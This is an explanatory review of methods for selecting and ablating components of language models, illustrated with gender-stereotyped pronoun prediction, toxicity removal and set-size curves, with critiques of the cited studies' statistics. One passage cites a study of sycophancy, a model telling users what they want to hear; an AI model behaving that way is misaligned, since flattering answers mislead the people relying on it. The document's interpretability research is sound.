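Which output quantity is used matters as much as which gradient is used. Veloso and Schütze scored neurons by their effect on the probability of the expected word, not on its lead over the opposite word. So on a prompt such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", a neuron may score highly because it supports "female" over "male", or because it helps the model to answer with a gender word at all. On some prompts, for example when it had to predict a name, the model gave the expected word a probability well under 1%, and Veloso and Schütze consider the neurons found with those prompts less reliable.

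Neurons that score high on stereotypical prompts may also be involved in factual gender. The 100 top-ranked neurons for stereotypical subjects, such as "nurse", overlapped heavily with those for factually gendered subjects, such as "sister". This helps explain why ablating the top 50 also damaged the model's handling of factual gender.

### Selectivity of activation

Another approach is to look for neurons that are more active on one type of text than on others. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) used it to find separate sets of feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each model on sentences of all three types and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. The sentences came from the datasets InclusiveGender, which has 8,600 sentences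 of each type, and GCGender, which has 4,176 in total.

For feminine neurons, with μ for the mean activation, σ² for its variance and p for the fraction of tokens on which the activation is positive, they computed

d = (μ_fem − μ_rest) / √((σ²_fem + σ²_rest)/2)

Δ = ln( p_fem / (1 − p_fem) ) − ln( p_rest / (1 − p_rest) )

r = (μ_fem − μ_rest) / |μ_rest|

The first is an effect size (Cohen's d), the second a difference in log-odds and the third a proportional difference. You et al. normalised the three and combined them into one score. A neuron counts as feminine if its combined score is higher for feminine text than for the other two types and it meets three thresholds, by default d ≥ 0.5, Δ ≥ 0.7 and p_fem ≥ 0.08.

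Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 1.0 on feminine sentences and 0.6 on other sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on both. Its d is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If its activation is positive on 20% of feminine tokens and 11% of other tokens, Δ is about 0.70. This neuron would narrowly pass all three thresholds.

Selectivity takes little compute, since it needs only forward passes through a collection of text. But its formulas don't include the model's output. A neuron can be highly active whenever "she" occurs in a sentence without affecting whether the model writes "she". This may partly explain why so many of the selected neurons were in early layers. The first six layers held 41% to 47% of them in Llama and 78% to 91% in Qwen. You and colleagues conclude that the models process gender early, but every InclusiveGender sentence contains a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun,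 and neurons that merely detect these words would probably be in the early layers too.

To test whether the neurons affect the output, You and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. When the target was feminine, the researchers switched off only the masculine and neutral neurons. They then measured the share of the text made up of words from lists of 127 feminine, 139 masculine and 112 neutral terms, and compared each share with that in the intact model's rewrites. If the method works, the target's share should hold steady or rise while the other two fall.

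This happened in nine of 12 combinations of model, dataset and target, and all three failures involved the neutral target. The changes were small. In Qwen on InclusiveGender, feminine terms rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra word in 590, while masculine terms fell by 0.04 points and neutral terms by 0.09. The largest gain was 0.89 points, for feminine terms in Llama. Two earlier selection methods often changed the text more, but in the wrong direction. When the target was feminine in Llama, one of them lowered feminine terms by 4.37 points and raised masculine terms by 3.54.

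Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged 200 rewrites from the intact model and 200 from the masked one. They found the target gender in 85.4% and 86.9% of the intact model's rewrites, and in 99.0% and 94.4% of the masked model's. They disagreed about whether masking harmed the preservation of meaning, which rose slightly from 98.0% to 100% in one annotator's ratings and fell from 93.4% to 85.9% in the other's.

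The results depended heavily on the thresholds. You et al. varied one threshold at a time on GCGender with a feminine target. The table gives the percentage-point change in each type of term for the default thresholds and the nearest alternatives.

| Thresholds | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (d 0.5, Δ 0.7, p 0.08) | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| d lowered to 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
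| d raised to 0.7 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Δ lowered to 0.5 | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Δ raised to 0.9 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| p lowered to 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| p raised to 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

You and colleagues take this as confirmation that the defaults are the best choice, but it is also a sign that the result is fragile. None of the 13 alternatives they tried raised feminine terms while lowering the other two, and eight made feminine terms less common. The GCGender test set has only 417 sentences, averaging 12 tokens each, so if the rewrites were about as long as the originals, a change of 0.07 points amounts to three or four words in the whole test. Differences this small could easily be noise, and an experimenter who picks the thresholds that give the best result will tend to pick favourable noise. The InclusiveGender results are more reliable because they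 rest on about six times as many test sentences.

### Why the sign matters

Some components oppose the target behaviour. Veloso and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 31 of Olmo-7B that ranked highly for several types of pronoun prompt. Multiplying its output vector by the model's final matrix gives its direct effect on each token's logit. When the neuron's activation is positive, the tokens whose logits it lowers most include "she", "her" and "herself", and those whose logits it raises most include "spokesman" and "handsome". Ablating it would then make "she" more likely. When its activation is negative, these effects are reversed.

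A ranking by magnitude puts strong supporters and strong opponents together at the top, and ablating both lets their effects cancel. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report a case in which ablating 50 neurons chosen by an unsigned score changed the target behaviour less than ablating 10. The unsigned score was |Δa_n|, the size of the change in neuron n's activation between two versions of a prompt. Their own score multiplies this change, with its sign, by the neuron's coupling to the output:

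I_n = c_n · Δa_n

For pronouns, c_n would be the amount that one unit of the neuron's activation adds directly to the logit difference between "she" and "he". It is computed from the weights alone, as the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the difference between the final matrix's vectors for the two words. Computing Δa_n takes two forward passes per prompt. The method needs no backward pass, so it also works on models whose weights have been compressed to low precision.

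A toy example with four neurons shows the cancellation. Δa is each neuron's activation on the "nurse" prompt minus its activation on the "man" prompt, so a positive score means the neuron favours "she" when the subject is a nurse.

| Neuron | Δa | c | c · Δa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| B | +4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| C | −1 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| D | +2 | +0.05 | +0.1 |

The logit difference on the "nurse" prompt starts at 1.98. This example assumes that the effects add and that the experimenter gives the chosen neurons their values from the "man" prompt. The top two neurons by |Δa| are B and A. Swapping both lowers the logit difference by only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, to 1.88, so "she" is still 6.6 times as likely as "he". The top two by signed score are A and C. Swapping both lowers the logit difference by 1.6, to 0.38, so "she" is only about 1.5 times as likely. Neuron C's activity favours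 "he", so its lower activity on the "nurse" prompt than on the "man" prompt supports "she".

After multiplying by c, the experimenter also needs to keep the sign of the product. Ranking by |c · Δa| gives the order A, B, C, D, so the top two are still A and B. Swapping the top three lowers the logit difference by 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 from swapping A alone.

This complicates the result of Liu and colleagues. They attribute the improvement to the sign, but their algorithm sorts neurons by |I_n|, averaged over prompts in a way that also removes the sign. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of the sign from the benefit of including c_n, which excludes neurons that respond to the prompt but hardly affect the output. The score also misses a neuron's effects through later layers, because c_n covers only its direct contribution to the logits. In Gemma models, which apply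 an extra normalisation step after each block, the uncorrected score also wrongly selects neurons in early layers.

To reduce a behaviour, it is safer to sort components by signed score and take them from one end than to sort by magnitude. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* ranks neurons from the most positive score down, because a positive score means that the neuron supports the correct verb. Sorting by magnitude is reasonable when the aim is to find every component that influences a prediction, in either direction.

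### How far different scores agree

Scores based on gradients or similar attribution methods tend to select many of the same components. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used several methods to each select 30% of the rows of weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared rows divided by the number that at least one of the two methods selected. For three attribution methods, the average overlap was about 0.63 to 0.68, so two selections shared roughly four fifths of their rows. Random selections of this size would have an overlap of about 0.18. The overlap between methods based on the size of weights or activations was less consistent, and in the MLP layers it was 0.44 in Llama and 0.37 in Qwen.

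Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, so it is useful to test whether the neurons they select matter. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight scores in Llama-3.1-8B. With each score, they took the top five neurons per layer on about a million prompts, grouped neurons that often ranked highly together, and counted the prompts that at least one group explained. A group explained a prompt if it was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. It was necessary if zeroing it changed the next-word distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and sufficient if keeping it while zeroing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers changed the distribution by no more than 0.2.

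| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top word's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next word's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two words | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
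| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Baseline with neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

The four scores that combine activation with a gradient gave similar results, so the choice of output quantity made little difference here. Gradients alone did worse, and the three scores without gradients did slightly worse than shuffled groups. Similar percentages do not imply similar rankings, since two scores can explain equally many prompts with different neurons. Every gradient score was a magnitude, so the results do not show whether signed or unsigned rankings work better.

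Shilov and colleagues also checked their preferred score against a set of neurons in one layer of the same model. Other researchers had used a different method to identify these neurons as performing addition. The score's 40 top-ranked neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 identified for plain sums and 14 of the 15 identified for sums involving weekdays.

The poor results for activation alone are not direct evidence against the method of You and colleagues, which compares each neuron's activation between types of text instead of using its raw size. But their score, like the bottom three and unlike the rest, contains no information about how the output depends on the neuron. A simple remedy is to shortlist neurons by selectivity and then rank them by signed attribution to the logit difference between "she" and "he".

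## Choosing a set of components jointly

A ranking scores each component by the effect of changing that component alone. An experimenter who ablates N components together wants the set with the largest joint effect. This set can differ from the N top-ranked components, because the effect of removing a component depends on which others are already missing.

Suppose the logit difference between "she" and "he" on the nurse prompt is 1.98, and five attention heads influence it. Head B uses the output of head A, so removing either one disrupts the same computation. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.8, removing B lowers it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by only 0.9. Removing head C lowers it by 0.5. Heads D and E can each compensate for the loss of the other, so removing either one alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1.5. Apart from these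 two interactions, the effects add.

| How the experimenter chooses two heads | Pair | Fall in logit difference | "she" relative to "he" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two highest individual scores | A, B | 0.9 | 2.9 times as likely |
| The best head, then the best addition to it | A, C | 1.3 | 2.0 times as likely |
| The best of all ten pairs | D, E | 1.5 | 1.6 times as likely |

Interactions of this size occur in real models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The effect of ablating six prominent heads together was only 17% to 24% of the sum of their individual effects. For a group of ten heads, it was 96% to 148%. For one kind of sycophancy, ablating the ten heads together had 12 times the effect of ablating the six, although the sum of their individual effects was only 2.2 times as large.

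There are too many possible sets to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Vig and colleagues note that choosing the best subset is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Practical methods therefore search only some of the sets, or use other information to decide which components belong together.

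### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds the set one component at a time. Let f(S) be the change in the target behaviour when the experimenter ablates the set S. Starting from an empty set, each round adds the component

c* = arg max_{c not in S} [ f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S) ]

The quantity in brackets is the marginal effect of c, meaning its effect when the components in S are already ablated. In the example with five heads, greedy selection picks A first. B's marginal effect is then only 0.1, so C comes next.

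Greedy selection tests every remaining component in each round, so choosing N out of K components takes almost N × K tests, and each test runs the ablated model on a set of prompts. Choosing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 5,120 tests, and choosing 50 of its 458,752 neurons would take about 23 million. Vig and colleagues used greedy selection for heads but found that it took too much computation for neurons, so they added neurons in blocks of 96, in order of their individual effects.

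In one study, swapping ten heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as swapping all 144 on sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The first six heads chosen by greedy selection were all in layers 4 and 5. Across four sizes of GPT-2, between 4% and 8% of the heads were enough, depending on the model and the dataset. So few heads can match the full set partly because many of the others have the opposite effect, which offsets part of the total when all 144 are swapped.

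Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the effect of the best set of the same size if the function f is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a component never lowers f, and submodular means that a component's marginal effect never grows as the set grows. Ablation effects can violate both conditions. Adding a head that opposes the behaviour lowers f, and the marginal effect of a backup head such as E rises from 0.1 to 1.4 once D is ablated. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their measure meets neither condition, but say that it behaves similarly to one that meets both.

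Greedy selection can miss the best set even when both conditions hold, because it never reverses a choice. Shilov and colleagues found an example when choosing settings for a clustering algorithm by the share of prompts that the resulting groups explained. The best single setting explained 5.74% of prompts, but the best pair, which explained 8.13%, did not include it. A greedy search would have started with the best single setting, so it could not have reached that pair.

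Despite these weaknesses, greedy selection does better than individual ranking in practice. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares the two in Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing the five heads that each method selects. The table gives the fall in performance, in percentage points, for both methods and the paper's own.

| Task | Greedy selection (5,120 tests) | Individual ranking (1,024 tests) | Compressed sensing (100 or 200 tests) |
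|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Compressed sensing is a statistical technique for recovering a few large quantities from a small number of combined measurements. The experimenter ablates many different random subsets of heads and records the performance y each time. A regression then fits

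y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where each row of Φ records which heads were missing in one run, and x contains an estimated effect for each head. The regression penalises non-zero effects, in keeping with the assumption that only a few heads matter. It also assumes that effects add, and treats interactions as noise.

Every measurement therefore ablates several heads together, but the method still chooses heads by ranking them individually. This ranking can differ from an ordinary one because each head's estimated effect is an average over runs in which various other heads are missing. Suppose each run ablates a random half of the heads in the example. E is missing in half of the runs, so D's average effect is halfway between 0.1 and 1.4, or 0.75. E's average is also 0.75, and the averages for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the method would correctly choose D and E. If each run ablated only 5% of the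 heads, D and E would average about 0.17 and rank last. However, ablating half of a real model's heads would probably leave no performance to measure.

The compressed-sensing column may overstate how well the method works. The paper separately reports averages over three random seeds, which are lower for all four tasks and only 18.3 points for rhyming. Mathematics is also an easy case, since two heads alone account for a drop of 35 points. When so few components matter, their interactions hardly affect the choice. ProxySPEX, a rival method that does estimate interactions, selected heads whose removal had almost the same effect on mathematics (41.9 points, against 41.1 for compressed sensing), but it searched only three layers, with a tenth of the runs its developers had used.

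### Learned masks

Gradient descent can search over all components at once if the choice between keeping and ablating each one becomes a matter of degree. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used this idea to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text. They treated the model as a graph of 158 nodes (the input, the output, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) connected by 11,611 edges, and gave each edge a weight w between 0 and 1. If the sending node's normal output is v and its replacement value is μ, the receiving node gets

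w·v + (1 − w)·μ

A weight of 1 leaves the edge intact and a weight of 0 ablates it. All weights start at 1, and training adjusts them to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + β(t) · R(w)

where L is the model's average loss per token. The first term discourages damage to ordinary text, and the second rewards making toxic text less predictable. The constant α sets the exchange rate between them. At α = 0.2, raising the loss on toxic text by 1 is worth raising the loss on ordinary text by up to 0.2.

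The third term keeps the set small. Li and colleagues describe R as a penalty on the number of ablated edges, which corresponds to R = Σ(1 − w), although the formula they print, Σw, would encourage ablation. The coefficient β(t) grows during training, so the search first finds a set that removes the behaviour and then trims it. Finally, the researchers round the weights, ablating every edge whose weight is at or below a threshold and leaving the others intact. An edge with a weight of 0.3 still carried part of its signal during training, so rounding changes the model, and the rounded mask needs a separate test.

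Unlike a ranking, the loss accounts for interactions between components because the model runs with the whole mask at every step. Li and colleagues also see an advantage over fine-tuning the model's weights. A mask has only 11,611 adjustable numbers, compared with GPT-2's 117 million parameters, so it has less capacity to memorise the toxic examples instead of disabling the behaviour in general.

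For ordinary text they used 10,000 samples of web pages, and for toxic text they used posts from 4chan's politics board that an automatic classifier had rated highly toxic. They trained one mask that replaced edge values with zero, which ablated 12 edges, and another that replaced them with means, which ablated 84. They then had each model continue toxic prompts, and a second classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1.

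| Model | Mean toxicity of continuations | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges set to their means | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
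| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Ablating 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total, lowered mean toxicity by 28% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 71 to 72. On the prompts where the original model's continuations were most toxic, the toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The 84-edge mask lowered toxicity further and slightly reduced the loss on ordinary text. The two masks also differ in their replacement values and in α, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to size alone.

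The other three rows are baselines that change the model's weights. Joint fine-tuning minimises the first two terms of the same loss. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict toxic text badly.

Joint fine-tuning achieved the best toxicity score, but the fine-tuned model's loss on ordinary text that follows a toxic passage rose from 4.617 to 7.402, a rise in perplexity from about 100 to about 1,640. Its continuations of toxic prompts may therefore be inoffensive because they make little sense. Gradient ascent achieved a toxicity score almost as good, although it ruined the model. The masks did much less damage in this setting but left most of the toxicity in place. Li and colleagues did not include a random control in this comparison, such as ablating 12 edges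 chosen at random.

The loss on toxic text is harder to explain. Training was supposed to raise it, and Li and colleagues define the removal of a behaviour as a high loss on examples of it. But the 12-edge mask raised it by only 0.073, and the 84-edge mask lowered it by 0.059. At α = 0.2, the 12-edge mask's increase offsets only about 0.015 of the 0.016 rise in loss on ordinary text. On the test data, that mask was therefore no better than the intact model by the first two terms of its training objective, even though its continuations were less toxic. This may be because toxic posts consist mostly of ordinary words, so a mask that makes only the offensive words less likely would hardly change the average loss but could change what the model writes.

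For gendered pronouns, an experimenter could replace the toxic posts with prompts of the "nurse" type. The first term would then need prompts such as "The woman said that" as well as ordinary text. With ordinary text alone, a mask could damage the model's handling of factual gender without much penalty, because factual gender affects only a small fraction of the tokens.

### Grouping by co-occurrence

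Greedy selection and learned masks both require a target behaviour in advance. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses together, and only afterwards asked what each group does. Their procedure has four steps:

1. On each of about ten million prompts, list the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores (activation times gradient) at the final token.
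2. Link pairs of neurons that appear on the same prompts' lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into densely linked groups, or communities, with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Test each community on another ten million prompts.

The second step corrects for how often each neuron is on the lists, since two neurons that are listed often will often appear together by chance. Suppose each of two neurons is on the lists for 1% of a million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 10. If they appear together on 200, they are 10 standard deviations above chance. Shilov and colleagues required at least 8 standard deviations. They ran the clustering at six resolutions, from coarse to fine, and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

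A community had to pass three tests on a prompt, all within the same layers. It had to be necessary and sufficient, by the same thresholds as in the researchers' comparison of attribution scores, and zeroing it together with the other MLP neurons in those layers had to change the next-token distribution substantially. Without the third test, any community would count as sufficient in layers that the prediction does not depend on. Whenever the researchers zeroed the rest of a layer, they left active a few neurons that ranked highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

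One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On random prompts ending in "an", zeroing this community changed the distribution by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Zeroing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the community and four of the neurons that are nearly always important gave a median of 0.053. Another community, of nine neurons, determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there".

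At least one community passed all the tests on 10.3% of the prompts. For comparison, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and layers. The shuffled communities passed on about 3% of the prompts. This baseline is well above zero partly because a prompt counts if any of thousands of communities passes in any combination of its layers, even if it explains only one layer's contribution. For the original communities, the figure was 8.7% when one community had to explain at least four layers and 3.3% when it had to explain at least 12. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed on 6.7% of the prompts.

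Shilov and colleagues' method can have low coverage even when the remaining predictions depend on only a few neurons. It can miss a group because too few prompts involve it. Its lists still come from individual scores, so a backup neuron that matters only when another is missing may never appear on them. The method also examines only the final token, so on "The nurse said that" it would not find the part of the relevant computation that takes place at the word "nurse", where Vig and colleagues made their swaps.

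Communities also have to be small enough to leave a matched control among the remaining components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups attention heads and ablates each group with and without its five best induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage by looking back at its first occurrence. In four models, the effect of ablating the five heads plus the effect of ablating the rest of the group came to well over the effect of ablating the whole group, so their effects overlapped heavily. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A random control with the same number of heads in each layer therefore had to include some of the group's heads. It shared 222 heads with the group, and ablating it destroyed 90.5% of the behaviour, compared with 97.1% for the group. Ablating a control of the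 same size drawn only from the other heads destroyed 2.9%, but that control could not match the group's distribution across layers. Neither comparison establishes how much of the group's effect is due to its particular heads.

### Human judgement over features

An experimenter can also choose components by what they represent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposed SHIFT, a procedure for removing a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant signal. The researchers first use attribution scores to find the sparse-autoencoder features that affect the classifier's decisions. A person then inspects the text on which each feature is most active and the words it promotes, and marks the features that should not matter to the task. The researchers ablate the marked features and, if necessary, retrain the classifier's final layer.

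The test of SHIFT used short professional biographies and classifiers built on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could do equally well by learning the profession or the gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The goal was a classifier that was accurate about profession and whose answers matched gender only 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

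The researchers used attribution scores to find 67 features in Pythia. They judged 55 of them irrelevant and set them to zero. Some of these, for instance, promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. In Gemma, they set 43 of 46 features to zero. The table gives each classifier's agreement with profession and gender, and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
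|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features with most effect on gender ablated | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons with most effect on gender ablated | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
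| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender in both models. Retraining on the same biased data did not bring the reliance back, and the result was almost as good as training on balanced data. However, the random control is weak because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text, so zeroing 55 of them at random would change little.

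A more informative comparison is with the features that had the most effect on gender, which Marks and colleagues selected using labelled, balanced data that SHIFT does not use. They ablated the same number of these features. In Pythia, the features chosen by human judgement did as well on average and 13 points better on the worst group, but in Gemma they did somewhat worse on both. Ablating the neurons with the most effect on gender worked much less well, and in Gemma it slightly increased the reliance on gender. The researchers explain that these neurons also help to identify the profession. They could not apply human judgement to neurons because almost none were interpretable.

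Annotators may judge features differently, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. The biography task also made these judgements easier, because anything to do with gender was irrelevant to it. For pronouns, a feature that represents femaleness may support "she" after both "nurse" and "woman". Labelling this feature correctly would not settle whether to ablate it, because ablating it to remove the stereotype would also damage factual gender.

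### Sets to keep and sets to remove

Many methods search for a small set of components that is sufficient for a behaviour, on the assumption that these components are responsible for it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this assumption on the prompt "The princess lost", using their rank-one weight pieces. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after this prompt. They learned an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token position, keeping the total importance as low as possible while the model still predicted "her".

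With plain masking, the model runs with each piece multiplied by its importance g, so a piece with g = 0 is absent. With adversarial masking, the multiplier can take any value from g to 1, and an optimiser searches for the combination of values that damages the prediction most. Pieces with g = 0 can therefore return at any strength, while pieces with g = 1 always remain. If the unimportant pieces are irrelevant, no combination of them should affect the prediction.

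Adversarial masking is stricter than plain masking, which removes all the unimportant components together. Two components that push the prediction in opposite directions can cancel, so removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. Plain masking would count both as unimportant, but adversarial masking would detect their effects.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her", plain masking | Others restored at random strengths | Others restored adversarially |
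|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (selected with plain masking) | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 (selected with random and adversarial masking) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes object pronouns. The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost", so they do not merely memorise one sentence. However, the set lacks the pieces that suppress other predictions. Plain masking hides this gap because it removes the competing pieces too. Restoring the missing pieces at random strengths did not reveal the problem either. A set of 14 pieces selected with random masking also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masking.

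The 150-piece set is also an incomplete account, since its probability fell from 1.000 to 0.443 in an adversarial search of only four steps, and a longer search might lower it further. In a test of the whole decomposition on ordinary text, the KL divergence from the intact model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimiser can combine tiny effects from many inactive pieces into a large one. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that people might realistically perform.

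Plain masking can also mislead an experimenter about what to remove, because pieces that are essential in the intact model can look unnecessary in a reduced one. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 158 pieces for predicting a closing angle bracket, to which the intact model gives a probability of 0.547. The set includes attention-output pieces in the second of the model's four layers. Removing these from the intact model lowered the probability to 0.015, but removing them from the 158-piece set under plain masking left the probability at about 1.000. To learn whether a set is worth ablating, an experimenter therefore has to ablate it with the rest of the model running.

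A set that is good to keep is not necessarily good to remove. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search for "his" after "The prince lost", they found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt at the same token positions. The shared pieces include those that detect the verb and promote a pronoun, so removing all 150 would probably damage pronoun prediction in general. Removing a single piece on the path that carries femaleness made "his" the top prediction. The six pieces that suffice for "his" also predict "his" when the prompt is about a princess, which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something carries the information that the subject is female.

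Li and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of their graph. A sufficient set has to contain a complete path from the input to the output, whereas a set whose ablation removes the behaviour has to cut every path. Such a cut can be much smaller than the circuit it disables. In Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject-verb agreement, reproducing most of the behaviour took about 100 features in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B, but ablating only a few eliminated it.

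To remove the gender information but keep the pronoun, an experimenter could start from the 55 pieces in the princess set but not in the prince set, and look for the smallest cut among them. Adversarial masking is less important here than for explaining a prediction, because a removal involves only one configuration, in which the chosen set is missing and everything else runs normally. The prompts have to vary, however, because a cut that works after "princess" may leave open another path that the model uses after "nurse".

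## How the target behaviour changes as more components are removed

A set-size curve plots the target behaviour against N, the number of ablated components. Researchers use it to judge how many components the behaviour depends on. The curve's shape also depends on the order of removal, the replacement value and the measure of the behaviour, so two experimenters can get very different curves for the same behaviour in the same model.

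### Building the curve

To find out how fast "she" loses its lead over "he" on prompts of the "nurse" type, an experimenter can

1. rank the components on one set of prompts and keep that order from then on
2. form nested sets, so that the set of 20 components contains the whole set of 10
3. ablate each set and measure the logit difference on prompts that played no part in the ranking
4. repeat the measurement with random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the same layers
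5. estimate the uncertainty of every point.

With m(x) for the intact model's logit difference on prompt x, and m_N(x) for its value after the ablation of the top N components, the total change is

D(N) = average over held-out prompts of [ m(x) − m_N(x) ]

The part that general damage does not explain is D(N) − D_random(N).

Held-out prompts matter because some components rank highly by luck. These components look more important than they are on the prompts used for the ranking, so the curve falls too steeply at the start. Arora and colleagues ranked components on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 500 pairs for each. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 pairs and about 2 with 500. Neighbouring points on a curve share most of their components and all of their prompts, so their errors tend to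 go in the same direction, and a smooth curve can still be too high or too low throughout.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four random sets. If a chosen set were no better than a random one, it would still do the most damage of the five about 20% of the time. With 19 random sets, that probability falls to 5%.

The number of components removed is hard to compare between studies because they define a component differently. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two components. *RelP* (2025), the paper that proposed relevance patching, found that ablating a few sparse-autoencoder features sharply reduced subject-verb agreement, whereas a similar effect in Pythia took hundreds of neurons. The curve for the same behaviour can therefore be steep when features are removed and shallow when neurons are removed.

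### How the measure changes the shape

Suppose that for every ten components removed, the logit of "she" falls by 1 and all other logits stay the same. Starting from GPT-2's probabilities on the nurse prompt, the results would be as follows.

| N | Logit difference | Probability of "she" | p(he)/p(she) | More likely pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 22.4% | 0.14 | she |
| 10 | 0.98 | 9.6% | 0.38 | she |
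| 20 | −0.02 | 3.8% | 1.02 | he |
| 30 | −1.02 | 1.4% | 2.78 | he |
| 40 | −2.02 | 0.5% | 7.56 | he |
| 50 | −3.02 | 0.2% | 20.5 | he |

The logit difference falls in a straight line. The probability of "she" seems to level off, since the first ten components remove 12.8 points and the last ten only 0.3. An experimenter who plotted only the probability might conclude that the first ten components matter most, although each group of ten lowers the logit difference by the same amount. The ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities instead changes faster as more components are removed. Accuracy on a single prompt changes in one step, because it depends only on which pronoun is more likely. Averaged over many prompts with different starting margins, accuracy changes gradually.

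The starting probability also matters. If "she" began at 99.9% and each step lowered its logit by 1, its probability would still be 87% after five steps but only 48% after seven. The same steady fall in the logit would then look like a threshold in the probability.

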